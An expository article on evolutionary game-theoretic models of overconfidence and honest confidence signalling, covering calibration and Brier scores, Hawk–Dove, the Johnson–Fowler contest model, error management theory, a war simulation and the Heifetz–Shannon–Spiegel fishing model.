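# Evolutionary Models of Strategic Overconfidence and Honest Confidence Signalling

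## Confidence, calibration and the evolutionary question

Confidence is a person's, animal's or machine's estimate of its own ability or of how likely it is to be right. When two doctors disagree, a patient does well to follow the more confident one, provided that doctor is also right more often. But if patients follow the more confident doctor, each doctor has a reason to sound more confident than the evidence allows. Evolutionary models of overconfidence start from this conflict. Accurate confidence benefits a group by helping its members decide whom to trust, but exaggeration can benefit the individual, so it is not obvious why selection would keep confidence accurate.

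Suppose a homeowner calls a roofer about a leak, and the roofer thinks there is a 70% chance that the cause is the flashing, the metal strip that seals the joint between roof and chimney. That 70% is his private confidence, and the probability he tells the homeowner is his confidence report. If he says 95%, he is bluffing, because his report is higher than his private confidence. If he instead sincerely believes the 95%, but the flashing turns out to be the cause only 70% of the time on similar evidence, he is overconfident, and his report is too high even though it honestly states what he believes.

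The homeowner hears the same words from a bluffing roofer as from an overconfident one. But the bluffer still knows the odds and can bring materials for the second most likely cause, while the overconfident roofer leaves them behind. Bluffing thus seems to win the same trust with less harm to the roofer's own decisions, so any theory on which evolution favours overconfidence needs to explain why bluffing would not have done as well.

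### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often those claims come true. When a calibrated person makes claims at 70%, 70% of them come true. Calibration is a property of a series of claims, not of any single claim. The invented records below cover sixty diagnoses by each of two roofers.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses by each roofer | First roofer right | Second roofer right |
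|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| 80% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| 95% | 20 | 19 (95%) | 14 (70%) |

The first roofer is calibrated, and the second states too much confidence at every level. A homeowner who knew the second roofer's record could still use his reports by reading "95%" as 70%. But she could not tell from the record whether he bluffs or overrates himself, because it contains only his reports and the outcomes, not his private confidence.

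Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten real forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who had announced a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone choose a dry day. Brier wanted a measure that would distinguish calibrated forecasts from useful ones and give forecasters no reason to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believed.

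His score for a single forecast is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. These sums are then averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The constant 30% forecast scores 0.42, and the ten real forecasts scored 0.19. For yes-or-no claims, most people now count only the probability of "yes", which halves the score, so it runs from 0 to 1.

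On this halved scale, a roofer who believes 70% faces the following penalties if his belief is right:

| Report | Penalty if the diagnosis is right | Penalty if it is wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

Of these three reports, 95% has the highest average penalty, higher even than the noncommittal one. In general, if *p* is the true probability and *f* the report, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The roofer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when he reports *p*. A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability reports under which stating one's true estimate maximises the expected payment (or minimises the expected penalty). Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he announces only zeros and ones without the skill to justify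 them.

That remark holds only where someone keeps score over many forecasts. On any one job, the bluffer has a 70% chance of beating the honest report, with a penalty of 0.0025 against 0.09. He does worse on average only because his occasional errors carry such large penalties. A proper scoring rule also does not directly correct overconfidence. A roofer who sincerely believes 95% expects an average penalty of 0.0475 but incurs an average of 0.2725. The rule gives him a reason to report what he believes, but he has to learn from his results that the belief is wrong.

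### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers at least three errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) argued that researchers had wrongly treated them as one. A roofer overestimates himself if he thinks he finds the cause of eight leaks in ten but finds only six. He overplaces himself if he ranks himself above the other roofers in town but is no better. Overprecision is excessive certainty, as when he gives price ranges that he calls 90% certain but the final bill falls outside them half the time.

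To measure all three at once, Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes that ranged from easy to very hard. The students assigned probabilities to the possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Each set of probabilities earned two dollars minus its Brier score, as Brier originally defined it. Honest answers therefore paid best, which gives some reason to read them as private confidence rather than boasting.

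On the hard quizzes, students got 0.71 questions right on average but, before seeing the answers, thought they had got 1.50. Although they overestimated their own scores, they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other participant. Both errors reversed on the easy quizzes, where students scored 8.86 on average, estimated 8.64, and placed themselves 0.48 points too high. The ranges to which students gave about 90.5% probability contained the true score 73.1% of the time, and this overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty.

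Moore and Healy explain the first two results by imperfect information rather than vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so a sensible guess about either stays close to what they expected beforehand. Before the quiz, the students expected both themselves and others to get a little over five answers correct. After a very hard quiz, they lowered their guess about themselves too little, and their guess about others even less. They therefore overestimated their own scores but still believed that others had done better.

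Some apparent bias may be reasonable guessing from poor information, and so need no adaptive benefit to explain it. A theory that people always think too well of themselves does not easily explain the hard quizzes, where they ranked themselves too low. Overprecision is the better candidate for further explanation, since Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain it. The kinds of overconfidence also bear on different decisions. Placement matters when deciding whether to fight a rival over food, while the decision to trust a roofer's diagnosis depends on how sure the roofer ought to be of it.

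### Evolutionary stability

Evolutionary game theory provides a test for whether a behaviour can last, which is needed to ask whether selection would preserve accurate confidence. It studies populations in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common the alternatives are. Its standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two individuals meet over a resource worth *V*. A Hawk attacks and continues until it is injured or the opponent retreats. A Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Two Hawks fight, each with an even chance of an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*, and two Doves share. The entries give the payoff to the individual on the left, with *V* smaller than *C*.

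| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| **Dove** | 0 | *V*/2 |

Neither behaviour can take over. A lone Hawk among Doves wins every contest, while a lone Dove among Hawks avoids fights that have a negative average payoff. The two do equally well when the share of Hawks is *V*/*C*. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives an example with *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, in which the two balance at 20% Hawks. A Hawk then earns 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 per contest, and a Dove earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Hawks do better than Doves and spread when their share is below this level, and do worse and decline when it is above.

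A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once the population has adopted it. Formally, *S* is stable if, for every alternative *M*, either *S* earns more against *S* than *M* does, or the two earn the same against *S* and *S* earns more against *M* than *M* earns against itself. Playing Hawk one time in five meets the second condition. Every strategy earns 0.8 against a population that plays this mixture, but the mixture earns −0.8 against pure Hawks, where Hawks earn −4, and 1.2 against pure Doves, where Doves earn 1.

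A stable outcome is not necessarily good for the population. If everyone played Dove, each would earn 1 per contest, more than the 0.8 at the stable mixture, but Hawks would still invade. Similarly, a population of honest reporters might do better than one with some bluffers and still be open to invasion by bluffers. The argument also doesn't depend on genes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the "evolution" in these models can be a change in beliefs and norms, with successful behaviour spreading because others adopt it.

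The standard Hawk–Dove game does not model confidence, because its contestants are equally strong and have no difference in ability to misjudge. When modellers let contestants differ in ability and misperceive the difference, they can test whether accurate self-assessment is stable. In some of these models, overconfidence is stable instead.

### Signals, and the sharing of confidence

Confidence reports add a second party, the receiver, who acts on what the sender reports. A report is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be verified when the receiver hears it. The roofer's "95% sure" fits that description. A costly signal stays informative because senders who have the signalled quality face a lower cost, or gain more, from sending it. Suppose the roofer offers to refund a $1,000 repair if the leak comes back. A roofer who is right 95% of the time expects the offer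 to cost him $50 a job, and one who is right 70% of the time expects it to cost $300. If the offer wins either of them an extra $200 of business per job, only the first will want to make it, so the homeowner can learn about the roofer's accuracy from the offer.

Some psychologists hold that people are aware of their confidence because they need to share it. The mind monitors much of its own working without awareness. Typists slow down after errors they do not know they have made, and rats and monkeys decline tests they are likely to fail. This monitoring is called metacognition, and its unconscious form seems to be enough for an animal acting alone. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* that explicit metacognition, which a person can put into words, helps people coordinate. A hunter's brain can weigh what he sees against what he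 hears, but it has no access to the reliability of another hunter's eyesight unless that hunter reports it. The modest version of the claim is that explicit metacognition serves this function when people act together, and the bold version is that it evolved to do so, through genetic selection, cultural selection or both. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) stress culture in *Knowing Ourselves Together*. They argue that people learn from others how to tell uncertainty from fear and how to match private feelings to public words, so that "sure" does not mean 85% to the speaker and 75% to the listener. Pairs of people make better perceptual judgements when they exchange confidence, but Shea and colleagues call the support for their hypothesis limited. Heyes and colleagues find more evidence that people learn these skills from one another than that cultural selection shaped them.

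The proposal assumes that people report their confidence honestly enough for others to use the reports. Two people who judge a faint image together, and who both want the right answer, have no reason to mislead each other, but the roofer may have a reason to mislead the homeowner. If senders exaggerated freely, receivers would do better to ignore them, and the advantage that explicit confidence is supposed to have brought would disappear. Something must therefore limit exaggeration, whether shared interests, costly signals, reputation or a scoring rule, and the proposal leaves this mechanism unspecified.

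In each case, which of these is at work, if any, depends on who gains from a false estimate, who bears the loss from the error, and who can check the estimate. The roofer gains the job. The homeowner pays for the wrong repair unless the roofer refunds her. The next heavy rain tests the diagnosis, but a homeowner with one leak in ten years can hardly tell from that single result whether "95%" meant 95% or 70%.

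## Contests for a resource: the Johnson–Fowler model

Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011) models a contest much like Hawk–Dove, except that the two sides differ in strength and must judge the difference before deciding whether to compete. In this model, selection favours individuals who overestimate their own strength when the prize is large enough relative to the cost of a fight. Such individuals can invade a population whose members judge their own strength correctly.

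### The claim rule

Suppose two hyenas reach a carcass at the same moment, and each either claims it or walks away. If only one claims it, that hyena gets the carcass, worth *r*, without a fight. If both claim it, they fight and the stronger one gets it. The fight reduces each hyena's payoff by *c*, whereas in Hawk–Dove it reduces only the loser's. If neither claims it, neither gains anything.

Let *a* be a hyena's true advantage, its own ability minus its rival's. The hyena with the positive *a* wins every fight. Across randomly matched pairs, *a* averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 in Johnson and Fowler's units. With normally distributed abilities, about 68% of pairs therefore differ by less than 1. Adding luck to the fights would not change the results, because *r* and *c* can equally stand for average gains and costs.

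Each hyena can misjudge a contest in two ways. Through perception error, it overestimates its rival's ability by an amount ε half the time and underestimates it by ε the other half, so these errors cancel out on average. It also adds a self-bias, *k*, to its own ability in every contest. A hyena is overconfident if *k* is positive, underconfident if *k* is negative, and unbiased if *k* is zero. Only the difference between the two abilities matters, so a hyena that overrates itself behaves just like one that underrates all its rivals. Moore and Healy call this kind of overconfidence overplacement.

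A hyena claims the carcass if it thinks it would win a fight. It claims when *a* + *k* is greater than ε if it has overrated its rival, and when *a* + *k* is greater than −ε if it has underrated it. The value of the carcass and the cost of a fight do not affect this decision, only what the hyena gains or loses afterwards and therefore which values of *k* spread.

The rival doesn't perceive *k* either. It sees the other hyena's true ability, plus or minus ε, so a hyena's overconfidence doesn't scare off its rival. Johnson and Fowler deliberately left out bluffing to test whether a false belief could benefit its holder solely through the holder's own decisions.

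The average payoff then depends on three probabilities. Let *W* be the chance that a hyena fights and wins, *L* the chance that it fights and loses, and *O* the chance that it takes the carcass unopposed. Its average payoff is

*W* × (*r* − *c*) − *L* × *c* + *O* × *r*.

Hyenas with higher payoffs leave more offspring or, if the behaviour spreads by learning, more imitators.

### An example in which the bias spreads

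Suppose two unbiased hyenas meet over a carcass worth 2, a fight lowers each one's payoff by 1, and each misjudges the other's ability by 1. If their true abilities differ by more than 1, both can tell which is stronger, and the stronger one takes the carcass without a fight. If they differ by less than 1, each hyena claims the carcass when it underrates the other and walks away when it overrates the other, and the two errors are equally likely. In a quarter of these close contests both claim and fight, and in another quarter both walk away and the carcass is wasted. Close contests are 68% of the total, so each of these outcomes happens in about 17% of all contests. Each hyena wins a fight 8.5% of the time, loses one 8.5% of the time and takes the carcass unopposed 32.9% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.66.

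Now put one hyena with *k* = 1 into this population. When it overrates its rival by 1, the two mistakes cancel and it claims exactly when it is the stronger. When it underrates its rival by 1, the mistakes add up, and it claims even if it is weaker by nearly 2. It therefore never walks away from a carcass it would have won, but it starts some fights that it is certain to lose. The claim rule gives these results for each pairing:

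| Hyena | Its rival | Gets the carcass | Has to fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 41% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Overconfident | Unbiased | 59% | 32% | 0.85 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 50% | 48% | 0.52 |
| Unbiased | Overconfident | 33% | 32% | 0.33 |

(The supplement to Johnson and Fowler's paper misprints the formula for the last payoff: the multiplier of *r* should begin with ¾ where the supplement has ½.)

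The lone overconfident hyena gets the carcass 17 percentage points more often than an unbiased one would, which adds 0.34 to its payoff. It also fights 15 points more often, which subtracts 0.15. All of the extra carcasses come from close contests in which it is the stronger animal and an unbiased hyena would have held back half the time. In half of those missed chances, nobody would have eaten. In the other half, the weaker rival would have taken the carcass unopposed, so part of the overconfident hyena's gain is the rival's loss. The rival's payoff is only 0.33, half of what it would get against another unbiased hyena.

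The bias spreads because it raises a hyena's payoff against either kind of rival, from 0.66 to 0.85 against an unbiased one and from 0.33 to 0.52 against an overconfident one. But once every hyena has the bias, each gets 0.52, a fifth less than when none had it. The stronger hyena now always claims, so no carcass goes to waste, but the weaker one also claims nearly half the time, which raises the share of contests that end in fights from 17% to 48%. A hyena that went back to judging itself accurately would get only 0.33, so no individual can gain by giving up the bias. This order of payoffs makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

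Nothing in the model corrects the error afterwards. A fight shows which hyena was stronger, but only after harming both, and each hyena keeps the same *k* when it meets a new rival.

Johnson and Fowler used these values of *r*, *c* and ε in a sample simulation. It starts with 1,000 individuals, all unbiased. In each generation, the program matches them at random, removes some with a probability that depends on how badly they did, and replaces those with copies of the survivors. It also mutates one individual, giving it a randomly chosen bias. Across their simulations, the populations generally settled where the algebra predicts, which for these values is *k* = 1.

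### When the bias pays

The levels of confidence that evolve depend on the ratio of the prize's value to the cost of a fight. With the two-valued perception error used so far, Johnson and Fowler found five kinds of stable population.

| Prize divided by fight cost | Populations that no rare alternative can invade |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | All overconfident, with *k* = ε |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mix of overconfident (*k* = ε) and underconfident (*k* = −ε) individuals; or, if ε is small enough, all unbiased |
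| Below 1/3 | All underconfident, with *k* = −ε; or, for some moderate values of ε, a mix of unbiased and very underconfident (*k* = −2ε) individuals |

The thresholds follow from the claim rule. When an unbiased estimate would put the rival within ε of the hyena, above or below, the hyena cannot tell who is stronger. Across all such contests, it is the stronger exactly half the time. It claims in all of them if *k* = ε and in none if *k* = −ε.

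Suppose everyone in the population has *k* = ε and a hyena claims the carcass in one of these doubtful contests. If it is the stronger, it gets the carcass but has to fight for it half the time, for an average of *r* − *c*/2. If it is the weaker, its rival always claims and it loses *c*. The average of the two is *r*/2 − 3*c*/4, which is positive only if *r*/*c* is above 3/2. If everyone instead has *k* = −ε, a weaker rival never contests the carcass and a stronger one does so only half the time. The average is then 3*r*/4 − *c*/4, which is positive if *r*/*c* is above 1/3. When *r*/*c* is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfidence is an advantage only while it is sufficiently rare, so the population settles at a mixture in which the overconfident share is (3*r* − *c*)/(*r* + 2*c*). When *r* = *c*, two-thirds of the population are overconfident and one-third underconfident.

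Accurate self-assessment can survive in part of this middle range, which the summary "overconfidence wins" tends to omit. Under Johnson and Fowler's conditions, an unbiased population is stable for ε = 1 when *r*/*c* is between about 0.56 and 0.90. This interval narrows as the perception error grows and disappears at an error of about 1.34. The mixed population of bold and timid individuals is also stable throughout the interval, so whether accuracy lasts depends on where the population started.

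The bias is the same size as the perception error, ε. If an unbiased estimate puts the rival ahead by less than ε, the rival may actually be weaker, so the contest is worth entering when the prize is valuable. If the estimate puts the rival ahead by more than ε, the rival is certainly stronger and, in an overconfident population, certain to claim the resource too. A bias larger than ε would therefore add only fights that the contestant is sure to lose. When contestants are more uncertain about each other, larger apparent deficits may be illusory, so a larger bias is advantageous. Without perception error, the weaker side would always withdraw, and a bias would bring no advantage. When fights are very damaging, by the same reasoning, greater uncertainty favours greater timidity.

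Two-valued errors keep the algebra manageable, but Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors drawn from a normal distribution, so that small misjudgements are common and large ones rare. The mixed populations then disappeared. Overconfidence evolved whenever *r*/*c* was above about 0.7 and underconfidence whenever it was below, and zero bias was stable only at the threshold. This result counts more strongly against accurate self-assessment than the result with two-valued errors. It is also less one-sided than the paper's title suggests, because it predicts underconfidence wherever fights are costly enough.

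The threshold stayed near 0.7 when three individuals competed for the prize. It fell when the fight itself reduced the winner's fitness by less than the loser's, to about 0.6 if the winner's reduction was 80% of the loser's and about 0.45 if it was 20%. Always fighting, as a Hawk does, is equivalent to an infinitely large *k*. Individuals with the moderate bias can invade any stable mixture of Hawks and Doves because they avoid the fights they are sure to lose.

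Because uncertainty plays a role in their model, Johnson and Fowler predict that people should be most overconfident where they understand their opponents or circumstances least, as with new technologies, distant enemies and untested leaders, so long as the prize is large. The model alone is not evidence that human overconfidence arose in this way. Such evidence would require some knowledge of what people gained and lost from contests over human evolutionary history. There are also other possible explanations for the same data, such as Moore and Healy's account, in which people make sensible guesses from poor information.

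### A false belief or a bold decision?

The main objection to the model is that its unbiased hyenas see themselves accurately but follow a poor decision rule, and overconfidence beats them because it corrects for that rule. A hyena's decision takes no account of *r* or *c*, so an unbiased hyena that judges its rival slightly stronger walks away, no matter how much food is at stake or how badly a fight would hurt it. It also treats its judgement as exact, although that judgement is always off by ε.

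A different correction would also work. A hyena with bias *k* claims whenever an unbiased estimate of its advantage would be greater than −*k*. In the example, a hyena with *k* = 1 claims unless its rival is ahead by 1 or more on that estimate. A hyena with no bias could follow the same rule, knowing that it may be the weaker of the two but claiming because the carcass is worth the risk. It would make the same claims as the overconfident hyena in every contest and earn the same payoffs, so selection, which acts on payoffs, could not favour either.

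Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argued that existing explanations of this type "are still lacking in crucial regards". They separate cognitive biases, which lie in what an animal believes or perceives, from outcome biases, which lie in what it does. On their account, outcome biases are suboptimal, but a cognitive bias can be optimal because an animal with a false belief may still act as well as it could. This distinction matters for the Johnson–Fowler model because every payoff in it depends on what the contestants do. The model shows that bold claiming evolves when prizes are valuable. Johnson and Fowler built in the assumption that this boldness comes from a mistaken belief when they made *k* the only thing that could evolve.

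Johnson and Fowler noted the equivalence themselves, showing in a supplementary note that their overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated the expected payoff of claiming and compared it with the amount of risk they were willing to take. They count this in favour of overconfidence. To do the calculation properly, an individual would have to know the prize, the cost, the chance that its rival will claim, its own chance of winning given what it has seen, and the distribution of its perception errors. An overconfident individual only has to compare two strengths. The dispute is therefore less about the mathematics than about whether evolution would have favoured the simpler rule.

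### Error management theory

The fullest case for the shortcut comes from error management theory, which explains many human biases as a way of avoiding harmful mistakes. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the theory to judgements people make under uncertainty, where one of the two possible errors has harmed fitness more than the other over evolutionary history. Taking a stick for a snake is a false positive, and taking a snake for a stick is a false negative. If one error is much worse, selection should favour a bias towards the other, even though the bias increases the total number of mistakes. In a contest over food, the false positive is to claim the food and lose, and the false negative is to give up food that one could have won. A large prize makes the false negative the worse error, so the theory predicts overconfidence under much the same conditions as Johnson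 and Fowler's model.

The standard illustration is a smoke alarm. Suppose that a missed fire does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm. The alarm should then go off whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,001, even though nearly all of its alarms may be set off by burnt toast. An engineer can choose this setting without any false belief about the chance of a fire, because he also takes into account the harm a missed fire would do.

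The illustration therefore supports biased behaviour but leaves open whether that behaviour requires a biased belief. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) criticised proponents of error management theory for being vague about what a "bias" is, and distinguished biases in belief from biases in behaviour. Any account of sensible decisions under risk would predict that animals act to avoid the worse error. The theory's distinctive claim is that false beliefs can serve an animal better than accurate ones. McKay and Efferson argued that this claim depends on some constraint that keeps the animal from forming accurate beliefs or from updating them properly on new evidence.

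In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), including Fowler and Haselton, tried to identify the possible constraints. The paper appeared in the same journal issue as the critique by Marshall and colleagues. Johnson and colleagues accept that a cautious policy can produce the same behaviour as a biased belief. A pedestrian may look carefully before crossing an empty road because he knows what a car would do to him, without overestimating the chance that one is coming. They then give two groups of reasons why evolution might still have produced the biased belief.

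The first group concerns the limits of brains. An animal can rarely keep track of how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does, since it may never find out that it made an error, let alone how many fewer offspring it had as a result. Even with this information, the calculation would take effort and introduce new mistakes. The second group concerns the limits of natural selection. A biased belief might need less brain tissue or energy than a calculation, allow a faster response, or require only a small change to existing mental machinery. Selection also favours only changes that improve on what already exists. If every path from a simple rule to a full calculation passes through stages that do worse than the simple rule, a population will stay with the best bias it can reach.

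These reasons are plausible, and they would break the tie between the two hyenas, but none of them is in the Johnson–Fowler model. In the model, thinking takes no effort, and no individual takes longer to decide or lacks a mutation. The unbiased individuals ignore the prize and the cost because the modellers gave them a rule that does so, and it remains to be shown that real animals are stuck with such a rule. Animals often do respond to stakes. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues themselves describe small birds that take greater risks in search of food towards the end of the day, when they may not otherwise survive the night. A change in the risks the birds accept would explain this as well as overconfidence at dusk would.

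A fixed bias can also do badly when the stakes vary, which the model does not show because it holds them constant. Suppose that the hyenas with *k* = 1 come across a scrap worth 0.3, while the cost of a fight is still 1. They claim it just as they would a carcass, and each loses 0.33 per contest on average, although it would have lost nothing by leaving. An animal that weighed the prize against the cost would leave the scrap and fight for the carcass. The bias is a good shortcut only if the stakes hardly vary or if it rises and falls with them, and in the second case the animal has to track the stakes after all. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge one version of this problem when they suggest that a bias that was once beneficial may be harmful now that the costs of conflict have risen.

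Johnson and Fowler have shown that if individuals decide by comparing strengths, and see each other imperfectly, selection will usually push them away from accurate self-assessment. This refutes the view that evolution must weed out false beliefs because they are false. The critics have shown that accurate beliefs combined with a greater tolerance of risk can produce the same bold behaviour, so such behaviour, even when it succeeds, does not show that selection favoured overconfidence. Showing that would require evidence about the limits on brains and on selection, and so far there are mostly only general arguments.

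Evidence about people might settle some of this, but it has to cover private confidence as well as behaviour. Before someone enters a contest against the odds, researchers can ask her to estimate her chance of winning, under a proper scoring rule. If she says 30% and enters anyway, she is accepting a risk, but if she says 60% and people in her position win 30% of the time, she is overconfident. Marshall and colleagues warn that such evidence is hard to collect, since cognitive biases are experienced subjectively and researchers can't ask animals about them. Jefferson argues that error management theory faces conceptual problems when matched with existing data on human optimism, and that some of the evidence goes against it.

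### Overconfident states at war

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, tested the idea in an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate agents follow the same rules. The agents are states that conquer one another. Unlike the rivals in the carcass contest, they fight several opponents at once, and what they win in one war makes them stronger in the next.

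The world is a grid of 30 by 30 provinces, divided at the start among 50 states. Each state has resources *R* and a confidence factor α, and it believes it has α times *R*, so a state with α = 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. The starting values of α vary widely around a median of 1, so the population begins unbiased. As in the Johnson–Fowler model, a state's bias affects only its own decisions. Its neighbours see its true strength, which determines who wins.

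In each round, every state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces. It then estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour and attacks the one it thinks it is most likely to beat, if that estimate is above a threshold, normally one half. A state fighting on several borders divides its resources among them. The attacker's chance of victory rises with its share of the resources the two sides commit, and equal commitments give even odds. The winner takes one province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, or some of its provinces become cut off from it, the stranded provinces become new states with the same α as the old one.

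Overconfident states came to dominate, even though the extra wars they started were all against neighbours stronger than themselves. In one typical run, the surviving strategy was to overestimate one's own resources about fourfold, and over 200 runs the median α of the survivors rose well above 1. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman then varied the size of the grid, its borders, the number of states, the decisiveness of battles and the initial spread of α, running every combination 50 times. The final median α averaged 1.6 across the combinations and ranged from 1.05 to 3.09. States with extremely high or very low confidence did poorly.

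One explanation for the success of overconfident states is the lottery effect. They fight more wars, and while many perish, a few happen to win several in a row, grow large and become hard to stop. Cautious states tend to fight only when a stronger neighbour attacks them, and they lose their provinces one by one. A second explanation is that aggressive states benefit from one another without any agreement, because several often attack the same weak neighbour in the same round and force it to split its defences. States in the model cannot form the corresponding defensive alliances, so this advantage is partly a product of its design.

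The last explanation is the attack threshold, and the objection to the Johnson–Fowler model applies here too. If states attack only when they think their chance of winning is well above one half, unbiased states pass up wars they would probably win, and overconfidence does even better. If states will attack at less than even odds, underconfidence does better. The best α seems to be whatever compensates for the threshold. At a threshold of one half, a state with α = 2 will attack a neighbour almost twice as strong as itself. An unbiased state that accepted correspondingly worse odds would start exactly the same wars. It would also choose the same targets, because doubling a state's estimate of its own strength doesn't change which of its neighbours is weakest.

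Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman reply that overconfidence differs from aggression and from risk-taking. An aggressive state attacks whether or not it expects to win, a risk-taking state attacks even though it knows the odds are poor, and an overconfident state attacks only when it believes it will win. They think overconfidence is the better mechanism because it takes some account of the odds, unlike pure aggression, and needs less information than a calculation of risk. The comparison with pure aggression is fair, but the argument about information is weaker, at least within their model. Every state in the model sees its neighbours' true resources and knows the formula that turns resources into a chance of victory, so an unbiased state would need no more information to accept longer odds.

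Most runs ended with a single state in control of the whole grid, so the final α is the conqueror's and doesn't count the many overconfident states that overreached and vanished. A strategy can prevail by this standard even if the typical state that follows it is destroyed. The measure suits someone who wants to know which traits the surviving states will have, but not the ruler of one of the fifty original states who wants to know whether to trust his generals' optimism.

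In these runs, states lost nothing in war except territory. When Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman made each side also lose resources in proportion to what its enemy had committed, the final median α fell as these losses grew, and overconfidence prevailed only while they were fairly small. They do not claim that overconfidence still benefits states today, given how expensive modern wars have become. But they add that the leaders who decide on war tend to share in its spoils and do not always expect or suffer its losses, so it is unclear whether greater losses would make those leaders less confident.

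## Overconfidence that rivals can see: the Heifetz–Shannon–Spiegel model

In the Johnson–Fowler model, a hyena's bias affects only its own decisions, because rivals cannot see it. If rivals can see a bias, they may give way, and overconfidence can then benefit even someone who would otherwise have made the best decision. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) worked out when this happens and how large a bias selection favours.

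Suppose two fishers share a lake. One works *x* hours and the other *y*, in convenient units, and the first catches α − *x* − *by* fish per hour. Here α is the hourly catch on an untouched lake, and *b* measures how much the other fisher's work reduces it. The first fisher's real payoff is her total catch:

(α − *x* − *by*)*x*.

An overconfident fisher overestimates her skill by τ fish per hour, so she uses α + τ in place of α. A fisher with a negative τ is underconfident.

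Heifetz and colleagues use the indirect evolutionary approach, in which agents choose by the payoffs they perceive but reproduce, or attract imitators, by the payoffs they really get. A fisher who expects her rival to work *y* hours works (α + τ − *by*)/2 hours, which would maximise her catch if her belief were true. In the basic model each fisher knows the other's bias and can predict how the other will behave. If the rival's bias is σ, the first fisher ends up working

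*x* = [2(α + τ) − *b*(α + σ)]/(4 − *b*²).

### Why a small bias can pay

Take α = 1 and *b* = 1, so that each fisher's work depletes the lake equally for both. (Heifetz and colleagues require *b* to lie strictly between −1 and 1, but the algebra also holds at these limits, where the numbers are simpler.) Two unbiased fishers each work 1/3 and catch 0.111. If one has a bias of 0.2, she works 0.467. Her rival sees that she will fish more and cuts back to 0.267. The overconfident fisher catches 0.124 and her rival only 0.071.

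Her bias affects her catch directly, through her own work, and indirectly, through her rival's. Had the rival not cut back, the extra work would have reduced her catch by 0.018. The rival's cutback adds 0.031. With a bias of only 0.02, the loss would be about 0.0002 and the gain 0.0023, so dividing the bias by ten divides the loss by a hundred but the gain by only about thirteen. The loss shrinks faster because an unbiased fisher already works the number of hours that is best for her, and a small change from that number hardly affects her catch. Her rival does not choose hours for her benefit, so even a small cut in them helps her. But against an unbiased rival, a fisher with a bias above 0.5 catches less than she would with none.

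An unbiased fisher could not get the same result by announcing that she will work 0.467. If her rival believed her and cut back to 0.267, she would do better to work only 0.367, which would raise her catch from 0.124 to 0.134. The rival can foresee this and has no reason to believe her. The overconfident fisher really will work 0.467, because she thinks it is best for her. Her false belief commits her to a choice she would abandon if she knew the truth. Heifetz and colleagues trace this argument to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on the value of commitment.

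The argument also partly addresses the objection that the unbiased hyenas in the Johnson–Fowler model follow a poor decision rule. Here the unbiased fishers weigh costs and benefits correctly, and overconfident fishers still do better.

### The direction and size of the bias

Visible biases do not always evolve towards overconfidence. The direction depends on three things: whether a rival's extra effort helps or harms the agent, whether it makes the agent's own effort more or less worthwhile, and whether a higher τ makes the agent work more or less. If Π is the real payoff and *B* is the difference between perceived and real payoff, the stable bias has the same sign as the product

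Π<sub>*y*</sub> × Π<sub>*xy*</sub> × *B*<sub>*x*τ</sub>.

The subscripts mark derivatives, taken at the efforts that unbiased agents would choose. In the fishing example, *B* is τ*x*, and the three terms are −*bx*, −*b* and 1. (The paper prints the second as *b*, which would give the wrong sign.) Their product is *b*²*x*, so the stable bias is positive whether *b* is positive or negative. Its size is

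τ = *b*²α/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²).

With α = 1 and *b* = 1, the stable bias is 0.2. A negative *b* describes people whose efforts help each other, such as two stallholders whose advertising draws customers to the same market. At *b* = −1 the stable bias is 1, so each stallholder believes that the basic return on her advertising is twice its true value. An overconfident stallholder advertises more, which makes it worthwhile for her neighbour to advertise more too.

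| Agent | The other agent | Agent's real payoff, *b* = 1, bias 0.2 | Agent's real payoff, *b* = −1, bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 0.111 | 1.00 |
| Overconfident | Unbiased | 0.124 | 1.11 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.080 | 2.00 |
| Unbiased | Overconfident | 0.071 | 1.78 |

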